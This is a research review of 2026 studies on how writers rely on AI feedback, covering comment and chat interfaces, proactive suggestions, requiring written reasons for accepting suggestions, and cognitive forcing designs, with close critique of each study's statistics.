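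Revising with comments took much more effort than revising with chat, although Lou and colleagues call the extra effort "moderate". Mental demand was 29 points higher with comments (d = 1.01), and effort was 32 points higher (d = 1.11). Students did not spend much longer with comments. Local edits averaged 453 seconds with chat and 456 with comments, and global edits averaged 405 and 435 seconds. The eight-minute limit may have hidden a larger difference, but these times don't support the paper's description of chat revision as faster, at least for local edits.

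Lou and colleagues call this effort a "desirable difficulty" and argue that it came from engaging with the feedback, not from a confusing interface. The questionnaire results give this some support, since students did not report significantly more frustration or time pressure with comments. Several students also described the effort positively. One said, "I was engaging my brain more", and another felt more confident because each suggestion was small enough to accept or reject deliberately.

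But physical demand also doubled, which harder thinking doesn't explain. Some of the effort presumably went into scrolling, clicking and typing. Lou and colleagues also mention that feedback loaded slowly, which may have added to the burden without improving anyone's judgment. A better version of the tool could remove some of this effort and still leave the decisions to the writer.

The students may also have guessed which interface the researchers preferred. They had up to ten minutes to explore AnchoredAI before the tasks began, and they discussed both interfaces with an experimenter at the end. Such a guess could have influenced their interview and questionnaire answers, though it is less likely to explain the large differences in pasting.

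### Who chooses the passage

In the AnchoredAI experiment, the student asked for feedback and the AI decided which passages to comment on. Joshi and Vogel's second experiment suggests that people feel more ownership when they choose the passages themselves. Thirty people either selected three passages for the AI to summarize or pressed a button and let the AI select them. On a 100-point scale, the median ownership rating was 50 when people chose and 7 when the AI did. Choosing required more effort (a median of 35, compared with 14) and took about 39 seconds longer, but 23 of the 30 preferred it. The AI tended to pick passages near the beginning, while people spread theirs more evenly through the document.

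In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2026) gave 30 people in 14 groups a shared editor for a week. The groups had both kinds of comments available and worked on real projects, most of them academic. They could set up AI agents with particular roles, such as reviewer or English teacher. The agents could not edit the text and posted suggestions in comments instead. A person could then add the suggested text, replace the original with it or copy it.

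Writers could get these suggestions by selecting a passage and tagging an agent in a comment, or by giving an agent a task for the whole document and letting it choose where to comment. Agents working on document-wide tasks posted 376 of the 468 comments, but writers accepted only 16 of their suggestions. Writers posted just 92 comments themselves, yet they accepted 136 of the suggestions that agents made in reply, which was possible because one comment could receive several replies. Of the 136 accepted suggestions, 88 were replies to the writer's own comment and 48 were replies to a teammate's.

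People created the tasks that produced the document-wide comments, although Lehmann and colleagues describe these comments as initiated by the AI. Only 7 of the 67 tasks had automatic triggers, and participants started tasks by hand 113 times, so they had asked for at least some of the comments they later left alone. The AnchoredAI experiment had a similar setup, with a request about the whole document and comments on passages the AI selected. Students in a laboratory with eight minutes and nothing else to do may work through such comments more patiently than people writing for their own purposes.

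Participants preferred to ask about a particular passage mainly because the reply appeared where they were already working and came as one comment instead of many. One person complained that an automatic task had left comments all over the document. The timing of acceptances fits this account. Participants accepted suggestions from document-wide tasks within about two minutes of their appearing, after 40 seconds on average, or not at all.

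Lehmann and colleagues did not assess whether the suggestions were right, so low acceptance is not necessarily a failure. A writer could also read a comment and fix the problem by hand, which would not count as an acceptance. People who ask for a specific change already want something like it, which makes them more likely to accept the reply wherever it appears.

### Offers of help that the writer did not request

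Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, studied an AI that offered help without being asked. For a week, 16 employees of a large software company wrote with AI "partners" that they could configure. One partner might look for claims that lacked evidence, and another might challenge the argument. Participants chose which events could trigger each partner, such as a pause in typing, and described when its help would be useful.

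When a partner had a suggestion, a small tag with its name appeared beside the text. If the writer kept typing, the tag faded after 15 seconds. Clicking the tag opened the suggestion, phrased as a question. The writer could stop there, discuss the suggestion with the partner, or press a button to have the AI write the change into the draft. The writer could then accept or undo that change.

Participants ignored 58.3% of the 1,100 offers. They opened 19.5% without having the AI write anything, and in the remaining 22.2% they used the button. These shares depended heavily on what the writer had just done:

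| Event before the offer | Offers | Ignored | Opened only | Had the AI write |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paused | 660 | 64.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| Finished a sentence | 295 | 55.9% | 15.3% | 28.8% |
| Selected some text | 145 | 35.2% | 10.3% | 54.5% |

A writer who pauses may be stuck or thinking productively. Selecting text shows more clearly which passage the writer is considering and that they may want to change it. Similarly, people in the shared documents mostly used suggestions about passages they had chosen.

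Participants who ignored an offer had not read the suggestion, so they were not judging it. They usually ignored offers because they knew what they wanted to write next. With autocomplete, writers have often read the suggested sentence by the time they reject it. A closed tag interrupts writers without showing them a new idea. Once they open it, the question inside can still affect which points they consider, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

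Participants accepted 84% of the text they had the AI write, but the researchers did not check its accuracy. Some participants were wary of the button. One thought people were "prone to just maybe always click it" and preferred to keep asking for suggestions instead.

The suggestions also opened by acknowledging what the writer seemed to be doing. One participant said this made them confident that the advice would be relevant. That confidence is reasonable, but it could also make people less critical of the advice. An AI can describe a paragraph accurately and then recommend something false, just as AnchoredAI can attach bad advice to the right sentence.

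Programmers also respond differently depending on when help arrives. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional developers for five days as an assistant made 229 offers to improve their code. The developers engaged with 52% of offers made after they had committed their changes, usually at the end of a piece of work. They dismissed 62% of offers made in the middle of a task, such as just after they had declined an AI edit. Timing may be only part of the explanation, because someone who has just declined the AI's help may not want more of it.

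An assistant that waits for a request interrupts less, but writers tend to ask about passages they already doubt. One of Zhang's participants said of using chatbots, "sometimes it's like I don't even know what question to ask." Another valued an offer that showed they were "leaning on just one side of the coin". A student who hasn't noticed a contradiction in their proposal may need such an offer, because they won't select the contradiction and ask for advice. Lehmann and colleagues propose a compromise in which the AI reviews the whole document but keeps its comments hidden until the writer chooses to step through them. They have not yet tested whether writers would open the comments or judge them more carefully.

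## Requiring a written reason for each decision

A writer who opens a comment can still accept it without thinking. Surveys and interviews published in 2026 suggest that students often do this, but provide little evidence of the rate.

In *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, Hossain and Nawmi (2026) cite a survey in which 94% of UK undergraduates reported using generative AI to support assessed work. It is harder to establish what students do with the output. In *Exploring English for academic purposes learners’ engagement with ChatGPT-4 in academic writing*, Du and Chen (2026) recorded the screens of eight students at a private language institute in China as they revised essays with ChatGPT, then played the recordings back to them. One student said she had just clicked "accept, accept" for everything. She called the process "meaningless" because she would make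 the same mistakes the next time she wrote.

She had in fact rejected 2 of her 26 suggestions. Together, the eight students accepted 246 of 316 suggestions, or 78%, but that rate doesn't show whether they accepted them passively. Another student, who also accepted 78%, rejected advice to replace a dash because sample essays on an official website used dashes the same way.

The eight students accepted 87% of suggestions about larger matters, such as content and organization, and 71% of those about language. The suggestions they accepted more often were probably the ones that needed more checking. Tao and colleagues note that AI feedback on grammar and clarity compares well with teachers' feedback, while researchers still disagree about its quality on content and argument.

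Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gen AI an editor or a revision tool?*, interviewed 18 first-year students in China and identified three patterns: passive reliance, selective use and critical evaluation. The researchers had chosen the students to represent these patterns, which they had already seen in the class's drafts and AI records, so the interviews cannot show how common each one is. The class had to copy out the AI's version and mark every change in colored pen. Even then, some students reported accepting the changes uncritically, and one explained, "It always writes better than I do."

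Students may also misjudge how much they rely on AI. In Ren's experiment, students without a reflection prompt rated ChatGPT's influence, and their ratings correlated only weakly with whether they had matched its answer (r = 0.24). Some mismatch is reasonable, because a student who already had ChatGPT's answer would match it without being influenced.

Students may doubt AI feedback without rejecting the bad parts. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence-Generated Feedback for Pharmacy Students*, 148 students rated AI feedback on their drafts. Only 34.5% to 54.2% agreed that the feedback was accurate, depending on the section of the assignment. Raees and Papangelis use a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. The pharmacy ratings address only the first requirement, and they don't show whether the comments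 students doubted were the incorrect ones.

Researchers can score writers' reliance on AI feedback by planting suggestions that are plainly wrong and checking whether writers accept them. Much revision advice, however, can't be marked correct or incorrect. Hossain and Nawmi argue that academic writing has no signal of correctness for scoring reliance, so they developed a questionnaire instead.

### Eight suggestions, four of them flawed

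Tao and colleagues tried this requirement in an upper-level data science course at an American university. Students had 20 minutes to write a proposal that took a position in a debate about teaching methods and explained how they would test that position with educational data. The drafts averaged 359 words. Nearly half of the students in the main comparison said they had already used AI on the draft, mostly to improve the writing.

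GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then wrote eight suggestions for each student's draft. Each part of the proposal received one sound suggestion and one with a planted error:

| Part of the proposal | Sound suggestion | Flawed suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory | Accurate, relevant support for the hypothesis | An invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references |
| Data | Useful details about data collection | An irrelevant data source |
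| Analysis | A relevant and feasible change to the method | An illogical interpretation of possible results |
| Writing | A fix for a real problem in clarity, organization or grammar | A structure unsuited to a proposal, with the hypothesis after a long background section |

All eight suggestions appeared together, with sound and flawed ones mixed, above a note that AI content can include mistakes. One of the researchers checked a sample of 152 suggestions. All the flawed ones had their intended flaw, but 5 of the 76 that were meant to be sound also had problems, such as overstating a theory. A few students who rejected "sound" suggestions were therefore probably right.

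The researchers randomly assigned students to one of three ways of deciding on the AI's suggestions. A batch group first chose whether to accept all, reject all or accept some, much as in commercial assistants. A second group had to accept or reject each suggestion separately. A third group did the same but also had to write a brief reason for each decision. The AI then revised the draft using the suggestions the student had accepted.

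Tao and colleagues treat the written reason as a cognitive forcing function, a step added to make people reason before they see or use an AI's answer. They cite a report of instructors in Australia who already require something similar, a "decision log" in which students write 50 to 75 words on each AI output. At that length, a log covering eight suggestions would run to 400 to 600 words, longer than the average proposal in the trial.

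### Fewer flawed suggestions accepted

The main comparison covers the 129 students who made separate decisions, with or without written reasons:

| | Separate decisions | Separate decisions with reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 65 | 64 |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Discrimination | 16 points | 45 points |
| Students who accepted all eight | 30.8% | 15.6% |

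Students who had to give a written reason for each decision accepted an average of 1.6 of the four flawed suggestions, compared with 2.6 for students who only had to decide. The difference was statistically significant for each of the four. Students who gave reasons also accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions, but this difference was not statistically significant, so they were better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones mainly because they rejected more of the flawed ones.

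Tao and colleagues summarize this result with an odds ratio of 0.18, which is easy to misread as an 82% drop in acceptance. The odds of accepting a suggestion are the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. In their statistical model, requiring reasons multiplied the odds of accepting a sound suggestion by 1.49 and the odds of accepting a flawed one by 0.27. The reported figure compares those two effects:

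**0.27 ÷ 1.49 = 0.18**

A result of 1 would mean that the requirement changed the odds of acceptance by the same factor for sound and flawed suggestions. The result was far below 1, so the requirement reduced acceptance of flawed suggestions much more than acceptance of sound ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.36, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is uncertain.

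There is weaker evidence that requiring written reasons made students less likely to accept every suggestion. The share who accepted all eight halved, but the groups were small and the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

A drop in the number of students who accepted every suggestion would explain only part of the improvement. The published averages imply that, among students who rejected at least one suggestion, those who only had to accept or reject each one accepted about 49% of the flawed suggestions, while those who also had to give reasons accepted about 30%. This comparison is rough because requiring reasons may have changed which students rejected anything. But it suggests that writing reasons also helped students who were already choosing among the suggestions.

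Students who accepted everything also decided faster. Without written reasons, they took a median of 53 seconds, or less than seven seconds per suggestion, compared with 121 seconds for students who chose selectively. With written reasons, the medians were 123 and 297 seconds. Accepting everything with written reasons therefore took about as long as choosing selectively without them. Some of those 123 seconds went into typing, so the extra time does not necessarily mean that students decided more carefully.

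### Separate decisions without reasons

In the batch group, 20 of 62 students (32.3%) chose to accept every suggestion, as did 30.8% of students who had to decide on each one separately. With separate decisions, accepting a suggestion takes as many clicks as rejecting it, so those students saved no clicks by accepting them all. This is some evidence against the idea that people accept every suggestion mainly because choosing among them takes more clicks.

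Students who accepted all eight suggestions may have saved effort by not reading them, which separate buttons do not prevent. They may also have trusted the AI or found every suggestion convincing. The trial cannot distinguish these explanations, though short decision times make careful evaluation unlikely for many of these students.

The groups were also small, so separate decisions could have raised or lowered wholesale acceptance by around 15 percentage points without the trial reliably detecting it.

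A configuration error further limits the comparison. Students in the batch group who chose to accept some suggestions should have been able to select several on the next screen, but could not. Their initial choice between all, some and none was still valid, but the researchers could not analyze which suggestions they wanted, so the trial has no discrimination score for the batch group. Separate decisions may have helped students choose better among the suggestions even if they did not reduce wholesale acceptance.

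Tao and colleagues conclude that the difference came from having to put reasoning into words, not from the extra clicks. They acknowledge that writing also takes time, which may itself improve decisions, and that asking for reasons hints that some suggestions deserve doubt. They argue that a hint alone would have made students reject more of the sound suggestions too. That is a good argument against general suspicion as the explanation, but a hint could also prompt students to read more closely, which could produce the same pattern.

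A hint would have to work better than the usual disclaimer. Every student saw the note about AI mistakes, but those who did not have to give reasons accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions. Warnings also failed in the autocomplete experiments and when people edited AI-written statements of their opinions. Unlike a warning, a required reason applies to one particular suggestion, and the student must respond to it before continuing. To separate these explanations, Tao and colleagues propose adding another group of students who would write something equally long without evaluating anything.

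### What the students wrote

The 64 students who had to give reasons wrote 256 of them about flawed suggestions, and these reasons show why students still accepted many of them. For every type of flaw, the most common reason for accepting the suggestion was vague approval, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable." Students could satisfy the requirement with a few words that would fit almost any suggestion. Those who accepted all eight suggestions typically wrote short reasons and sometimes repeated the same one.

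Other students gave a sensible general rule as their reason without checking whether it fit their own proposal. One wrote "Extra evidence always nice" about the invented theory. Some accepted the irrelevant data source because more data would make the results seem more credible. When the AI recommended putting the hypothesis after a long background section, some repeated its claim that this would improve the flow.

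Students were better at finding the error in logic than the invented theory. Those who rejected the illogical interpretation of results usually identified what was wrong with it, and 22 of the 64 did so. They could find this flaw by reading the suggestion closely, but noticing the invented theory required knowledge of the subject or a search.

Only 14 of the 64 rejected the invented theory because they questioned its truth or its sources. Some had tried to find the theory or the journal, and others knew enough about learning research to see that the claim was wrong. A few weren't sure and declined to accept it without checking, which is a good reason even though they hadn't found an error.

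A larger group, 24 students, rejected the invented theory because it contradicted or had nothing to do with their argument, and 18 of them gave no other reason. "Why would I propose evidence that goes against that?" one asked. These students made the right decision, but their reasoning would not help them catch an invented study that supported their argument, and it could lead them to reject a real study that challenged it, even though a good proposal should address such evidence. The 41% acceptance rate may therefore depend partly on the content of the planted errors, since a false reference that agreed with the student would probably have been harder to reject.

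Some correct rejections are hard to interpret. Several students dismissed a flawed suggestion as unnecessary, and some gave the same reason, "Not really necessary", for all four flawed suggestions. These students may have noticed a problem they couldn't explain, or thought the changes weren't worth making in a short proposal. Written reasons don't fully record students' thinking. The researcher who did most of the analysis also knew which suggestions were flawed.

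The students who identified the invented theory tended to draw on what they already knew. Tao and colleagues therefore worry that requiring reasons will mostly help well-prepared students and could widen the gap between them and less prepared students. They could not test this because the activity was anonymous and they had no measure of students' prior knowledge.

### Costs and limits outside the trial

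Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than current models would normally produce. The researchers chose this rate to observe enough decisions in one session, and they warn against treating 65% or 41% as estimates of everyday behavior.

Written reasons would also be less worthwhile if fewer suggestions were flawed. Suppose that only one suggestion in eight were flawed, and that requiring reasons still reduced acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points. The requirement would then prevent about one bad change in every four sets of eight suggestions. In the trial, students who chose selectively took about three minutes longer when they had to give reasons. At that rate, preventing one bad change would take about 12 minutes. That time is well spent if the bad change is an invented reference in a thesis, but probably not if it is a slightly awkward paragraph order. It may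 also take longer than 12 minutes, because students who rarely find errors may stop looking for them.

The trial covered one session of one course, and the activity was ungraded. Tao and colleagues suggest that grading might strengthen the effect by encouraging students to put more effort into their reasons. But a student who has to give reasons on every assignment may learn which short phrases are enough to meet the requirement. Outside a supervised classroom, students could have an AI write the reasons for them.

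GPT-4.1 was a low-cost choice at the time, and much stronger models have since replaced it. Its age matters less than it would in a study of natural errors, because the researchers had it produce the flaws on purpose. But a newer model's mistakes may be rarer, and harder to spot than an irrelevant data source. The researchers also did not assess the revised drafts, so it is unknown whether better choices led to noticeably better proposals.

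### More specific questions

When students only have to enter a reason, they must work out for themselves what to check. Tao and colleagues recommend adding prompts about which aspects of a suggestion to evaluate, what criteria to use and what evidence to look for. A student could not reasonably answer "worth adding" to the question "Have you found the cited study?"

Ren tested questions of this kind, though on multiple-choice problems instead of writing. The 228 undergraduates who worked with ChatGPT each solved 24 problems that involved logic, interpreting data or judging whether a claim was credible. They chose an initial answer, consulted ChatGPT and then gave a final answer. Before finalizing each answer, half of them had to answer three questions:

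- What was their own reason for the answer, before relying on the AI?
- Which part of the AI's explanation did evidence support, as opposed to fluent wording?
- What would make them reject its recommendation?

Students accepted ChatGPT's wrong recommendations 62.4% of the time without these questions and 39.7% of the time with them. The questions added about 18 seconds per problem, raising the average to 105 seconds. The drop of 23 percentage points is close to the 24 points in the writing trial, but the tasks were so different that this may be a coincidence. ChatGPT made its own mistakes in this experiment, so the result did not depend on planted errors, though its error rate of about a third was still high.

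Final accuracy improved much less, from 72.4% to 75.1%. Rejecting a wrong answer helps only if the student then finds the right one. In revision, rejecting a bad suggestion is usually enough, because the writer can keep the original sentence.

It is less clear whether the questions also made students reject good advice. Ren reports that both groups followed correct recommendations at similarly high rates. But the overall match rates, 59% without the questions and 47% with them, imply that students followed correct advice only about 57% of the time without the questions and 51% with them. That would mean the questions led students to reject some good advice, though inconsistencies in Ren's published figures make all these results less certain. Ren's experiment therefore supports the finding that reflection reduces overreliance, but it is weaker evidence that reflection does so without increasing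 underreliance.

### Training students to judge feedback and their own writing

Questions in an interface can remind students to evaluate a suggestion, but students also need to know how. Dai (2026), in *Rethinking AI-assisted writing instruction*, tested two kinds of training with 120 English majors at a Chinese university. Over six weeks, each student wrote and revised four argumentative essays of 800 to 1,000 words. They wrote the first and last without AI, and received 15 to 20 suggestions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the second and third.

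One kind of training gave students a four-step script for handling feedback. They identified the type of problem a suggestion addressed, judged whether the suggestion was valid and relevant, turned it into a specific revision and checked whether the revision worked. The initial training took 15 to 25 minutes. Students also recorded on a sheet what they did with each suggestion and why, so the script included a version of the written reasons in the trial by Tao and colleagues.

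The other kind, calibration training, focused on how students judged their own writing. They studied sample essays of different quality, predicted the score of each essay they wrote, and compared their prediction with the teachers' score. They then looked for a pattern in their errors, such as regularly expecting too high a score, and adjusted their next prediction. A student who overestimates a draft may see no reason to revise it, while one who underestimates it may accept whatever the AI recommends.

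Dai randomly assigned 30 students to each of four groups. The table shows how many points their essays gained between first and final draft, averaged over the last three essays, and how far their predictions were from their actual scores. Both use a 100-point scale:

| Group | Gain from revision | Error in predicted score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI feedback only | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| With the script | 6.1 | 4.4 |
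| With calibration training | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| With both | 7.9 | 4.6 |

The script added about three points to the gain from revision, whether or not students also had calibration training. The groups that had used it kept their lead on the last essay, when they had no AI feedback to evaluate. This suggests that the script helped them revise in general, not just respond to Claude. But these groups also received extra instruction and had to keep records, so the benefit may not come from the script's four steps in particular.

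The experiment does not show that the script helps students reject bad advice, because Dai planted no errors and the research team reviewed the AI's feedback for accuracy and appropriateness before students received it. Dai measured how often students put a suggestion to good use, but the published figures conflict. For the group with both kinds of training, the rate is 65% in a table and 75% in the text.

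A script also cannot supply knowledge of the subject. Students in the Cornell researchers' trial who followed its second step would have asked whether the invented theory was valid, but they would still have needed to recognize it as false or look it up. The step might have prompted more of them to look it up, which requires less knowledge than spotting the error from memory.

The evidence for calibration training is mixed. The students who received only this training predicted their scores most accurately, with an average error of 2.3 points, but they had already been more accurate than the other groups on the first essay. Dai reports that an advantage remained after adjusting for that difference. However, the group that also learned the script made the least accurate predictions, despite receiving the same calibration training. Dai suggests that learning to evaluate feedback and one's own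 writing at the same time may have been too demanding. Alternatively, the training may have had little effect, and the more accurate group may have been better at predicting its scores from the start.

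## Requiring thought before the AI's help can be used

In the classroom trial by Tao and colleagues, students gave their reasons after reading the AI's suggestions. An interface can also require thought earlier, by withholding the AI's help until the writer has waited, asked for it or written something of their own. These steps are cognitive forcing functions too, an idea from medicine, where doctors may have to complete a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis or explicitly rule out an alternative.

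Thinking first might have helped people in the autocomplete studies, who often had no view of their own yet to compare the suggestions with.

### Delaying advice about meals

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied forcing functions to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely examine each suggestion and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is. Explaining every suggestion helps little if people don't read the explanations closely, so the researchers looked for ways to make them think.

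The study's 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to remove the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavor. They made each choice from a list of about ten. A simulated AI recommended replacements and estimated how each would change the carbohydrates and the flavor. In a quarter of the questions, the researchers had it recommend replacing the wrong ingredient.

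Some participants saw the recommendation immediately, with its explanation and sometimes a confidence score. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- On demand: the recommendation stayed hidden until the person clicked a button.
- Update: the person answered alone, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.
- Wait: a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the recommendation appeared.

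A further group had no AI. Each participant used two designs, one after the other.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made both choices correctly, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
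| Made both choices correctly when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Requiring participants to think before using the AI's help reduced overreliance on its choice of ingredient by 16 percentage points. The AI still influenced them, since people with no AI were almost twice as likely to find the right ingredient on the same questions. Many participants evidently could have found the answer but stopped looking once they had a recommendation.

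Forcing also made no significant difference to performance over all the questions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. This is a rough estimate, but it would explain why the gain almost disappeared. People did 19 points better on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong and about 5 points worse on the rest:

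**(19 × 0.25) − (5 × 0.75) ≈ 1 point**

With a more accurate AI, the same changes would have made people slightly worse off overall. Requiring thought first is therefore easier to justify when a wrong suggestion does more harm than a right one does good. This is often true in revision, because rejecting a useful comment leaves the draft as it was, while adding a study the AI invented makes it worse.

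The three designs did not differ significantly from one another. This is a little surprising, because clicking a button requires much less thought than answering the question alone. The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference, so designers cannot use it to choose between kinds of delay.

### Low ratings and unequal benefits

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Later papers often repeat this finding, but the average ratings give it only limited support. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64). They also trusted the AI and liked the system slightly less, but neither difference was statistically significant. They found the task about equally difficult with both.

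The finding rests mostly on correlations. People who did better on the questions where the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system less. Some may have disliked the extra work, but catching an AI's mistakes is also a good reason to trust it less, and would probably make people less keen to use it again.

To see who benefited, the researchers also measured Need for Cognition, a trait reflecting how much someone enjoys mental effort, and split participants at the median. Among those who enjoyed mental effort more, forcing reduced the rate of following the AI's wrong ingredient choices from 77% to 57%. Among the others, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

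Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. This is a reasonable concern, but when the AI was wrong, both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). They differed more in getting both choices right, where people who enjoyed effort improved from 2% to 11% and the others from 3% to 6%. However, the researchers analyzed the groups separately, and a significant result in only one group does not establish that the benefits differed.

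The people who enjoyed mental effort also trusted and liked the designs that made them think first less than immediate advice, while the others rated both about the same. Perhaps people who enjoy thinking prefer to choose when to do it.

### An assistant that unlocks after the writer has started

Picking an ingredient takes seconds, but a writer who has to think first must produce some text. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, asked 398 people to write at least 200 words on the four-day workweek. Everyone had summaries of four sources, two favorable and two critical. The AI assistant had a guidance mode, which helped people develop their ideas, and a generation mode, which could write text for them. Both used the same Google model. There were four access conditions:

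- Human-only: people wrote without an assistant.
- Standard chatbot: people had generation mode from the beginning.
- Engage-to-unlock: people began with guidance mode. Generation mode became available once their draft contained a position and at least one point supporting it.
- Time-matched: people also began with guidance mode, but generation mode became available at the moment it had for someone in the engage-to-unlock group, whatever they had written by then.

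In the engage-to-unlock condition, a language model checked the draft, and a circle on the screen showed the writer's progress. A complete position filled half the circle and a supporting point filled the other half.

The time-matched condition was meant to separate the effect of thinking from the effect of waiting. It also showed that a delay doesn't ensure that people write down their own ideas first. Of the 60 people in this group who gained access to generation mode, 38 had not yet written both a position and a supporting point, including 16 who had written nothing.

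| Average | Human-only | Standard chatbot | Engage-to-unlock | Time-matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests to the assistant | – | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of essay copied from the AI | – | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Minutes writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes evaluating passages afterwards | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |

People in the engage-to-unlock group made more than twice as many requests as those with the standard chatbot but copied much less of the AI's text. Of the 107 people in the group, 98 unlocked generation mode, but only 46 used it. About four-fifths of the group's requests were in guidance mode.

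The requirement to write first probably doesn't explain the drop in copying, because the time-matched group had no such requirement and copied just as little. Both groups started in guidance mode, in which the assistant would not write the essay for them, and both could keep using it later. People with the standard chatbot never had this mode. Researchers could test whether locking the other mode at first is necessary by offering both from the beginning and seeing which one people choose.

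Su and colleagues did not grade the essays, so it is unclear whether writing first improved them. Essays from the engage-to-unlock group were about as long as those written with the standard chatbot but less similar to essays the model wrote alone. They also contained fewer counterclaims, which may be a small drawback of relying less on an AI that readily supplies them.

### Agency, effort and judgment after unlocking

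After writing, people rated how much they had felt in control, how satisfied they were with the essay and whether they would be comfortable publishing it under their own name. The engage-to-unlock group did not differ significantly from the standard chatbot or time-matched group on any rating. People with the standard chatbot had copied nearly half of their essays on average, compared with about a quarter in the engage-to-unlock group, but the experiment did not detect any effect of this difference on how much people felt the text was theirs.

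The engage-to-unlock group reported more effort than the standard chatbot group, with averages of 5.15 and 4.47 on a seven-point scale. Ratings of mental demand, time pressure and frustration did not differ significantly across the four conditions. People in the engage-to-unlock group also did not find the AI support more disruptive to their writing than people in the other two AI groups did.

Everyone then evaluated eight AI-written passages of about 150 words each on the same four sources, this time without an assistant. Four passages were sound, and the other four either misrepresented the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't justify. This tested whether people who had thought for themselves first would be better at spotting bad text later.

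Average accuracy ranged from 62% to 66% across the four conditions, with no significant differences, and people missed about half of the flawed passages. When people in the engage-to-unlock group did notice a flaw, they identified its type correctly 90% of the time, compared with 78% for the standard chatbot group. But this comparison leaves out the flaws people missed. Across all the flawed passages, the engage-to-unlock group found and correctly identified 44% of the flaws and the standard chatbot group 38%, a difference that was not significant.

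The engage-to-unlock group finished the evaluation almost five minutes sooner than the standard chatbot group. Su and colleagues suggest that thinking about the topic early gave people an understanding they could use later. The human-only group's time counts against this explanation, because its members had done all their own thinking but still took 21 minutes, close to the standard chatbot group's 22.

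Pacing may partly explain the result. The suggested time was 20 minutes per task, and people who spent longer on the essay may have hurried through the passages. Total time did not differ significantly between the conditions. But pacing does not fully explain the result, since the time-matched group also wrote for about 28 minutes and then spent 20 minutes on the passages.

Comparisons with the time-matched group are less reliable than the others because the researchers recruited that group separately, and a timer fault kept 14 of its 94 members from getting generation mode when they should have. The evaluation task also differed from revision because people judged passages unrelated to their own drafts. They might check comments more carefully when the essay is one they care about, or be more reluctant to reject praise for it.

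### Questions about the AI's plan

AI tools that handle longer requests often produce a plan before the text. If a student asks for a shorter, better organized proposal, the plan might be to cut the background, merge two sections and rewrite the conclusion. A mistake at this stage can affect the whole draft. Checking the plan is also less work than checking every sentence, so this could be a good stage at which to make people think.

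Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. GPT-4o had produced the plans and drafts in advance, and everyone saw the same ones. The researchers planted errors in three of the plans and carried them over into the drafts:

| Task | Planted error in the plan |
| --- | --- |
| Write a library notice (warm-up) | None |
| Analyze product reviews | An incorrect step |
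| Write a persuasive essay | None |
| Reorganize council minutes | A missing step |
| Summarize a news article | Irrelevant steps |

For each task, people read the plan and the draft and rated how ready each was to use. They then answered the questions for their group, rated the plan and draft again, and wrote feedback to the AI about any problems.

One group had to choose at least one step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed there, by picking from a list or writing an answer. Another had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

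The researchers counted feedback as accurate if it identified the planted error or, when there was none, did not claim to find one. Failing to notice a planted error counted as overreliance.

### Conflicting results on accuracy

People who answered the assumptions question had the lowest rate of overreliance, and people who answered the what-if question had the highest. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but neither group differed significantly from people who were asked no question. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless conclude in their abstract that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively.

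These results don't establish that the assumptions question works better than no question, which is what a designer needs to know when deciding whether to add it. The assumptions question may have helped people find errors, the what-if question may have made them worse at it, or both.

The researchers then used a statistical model to adjust for differences between the tasks and between people, such as their thinking styles and experience with AI. The adjusted results contradict the unadjusted ones:

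| Group | Rank by unadjusted accuracy | Adjusted accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumptions | 1 (highest) | 33% |
| Both questions | 2 | 42% |
| No question | 3 | 52% |
| What-if | 4 (lowest) | 58% |

In the model, the odds of accurate feedback with the assumptions question were 0.45 times the odds with no question. Taken at face value, this result means the question the researchers recommend made people considerably worse at judging the AI's work.

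Adjustment can change an experiment's results, but it would be strange for it to reverse the order of all four groups. The results for the tasks with planted errors also reversed. People were less accurate on them before adjustment but more accurate in the model.

The most likely explanation is a coding mistake that made the model predict inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. If so, the odds of accurate feedback would be about 2.2 times as high (1 ÷ 0.45) with the assumptions question as with no question. That would support the researchers' recommendation better than their unadjusted results do.

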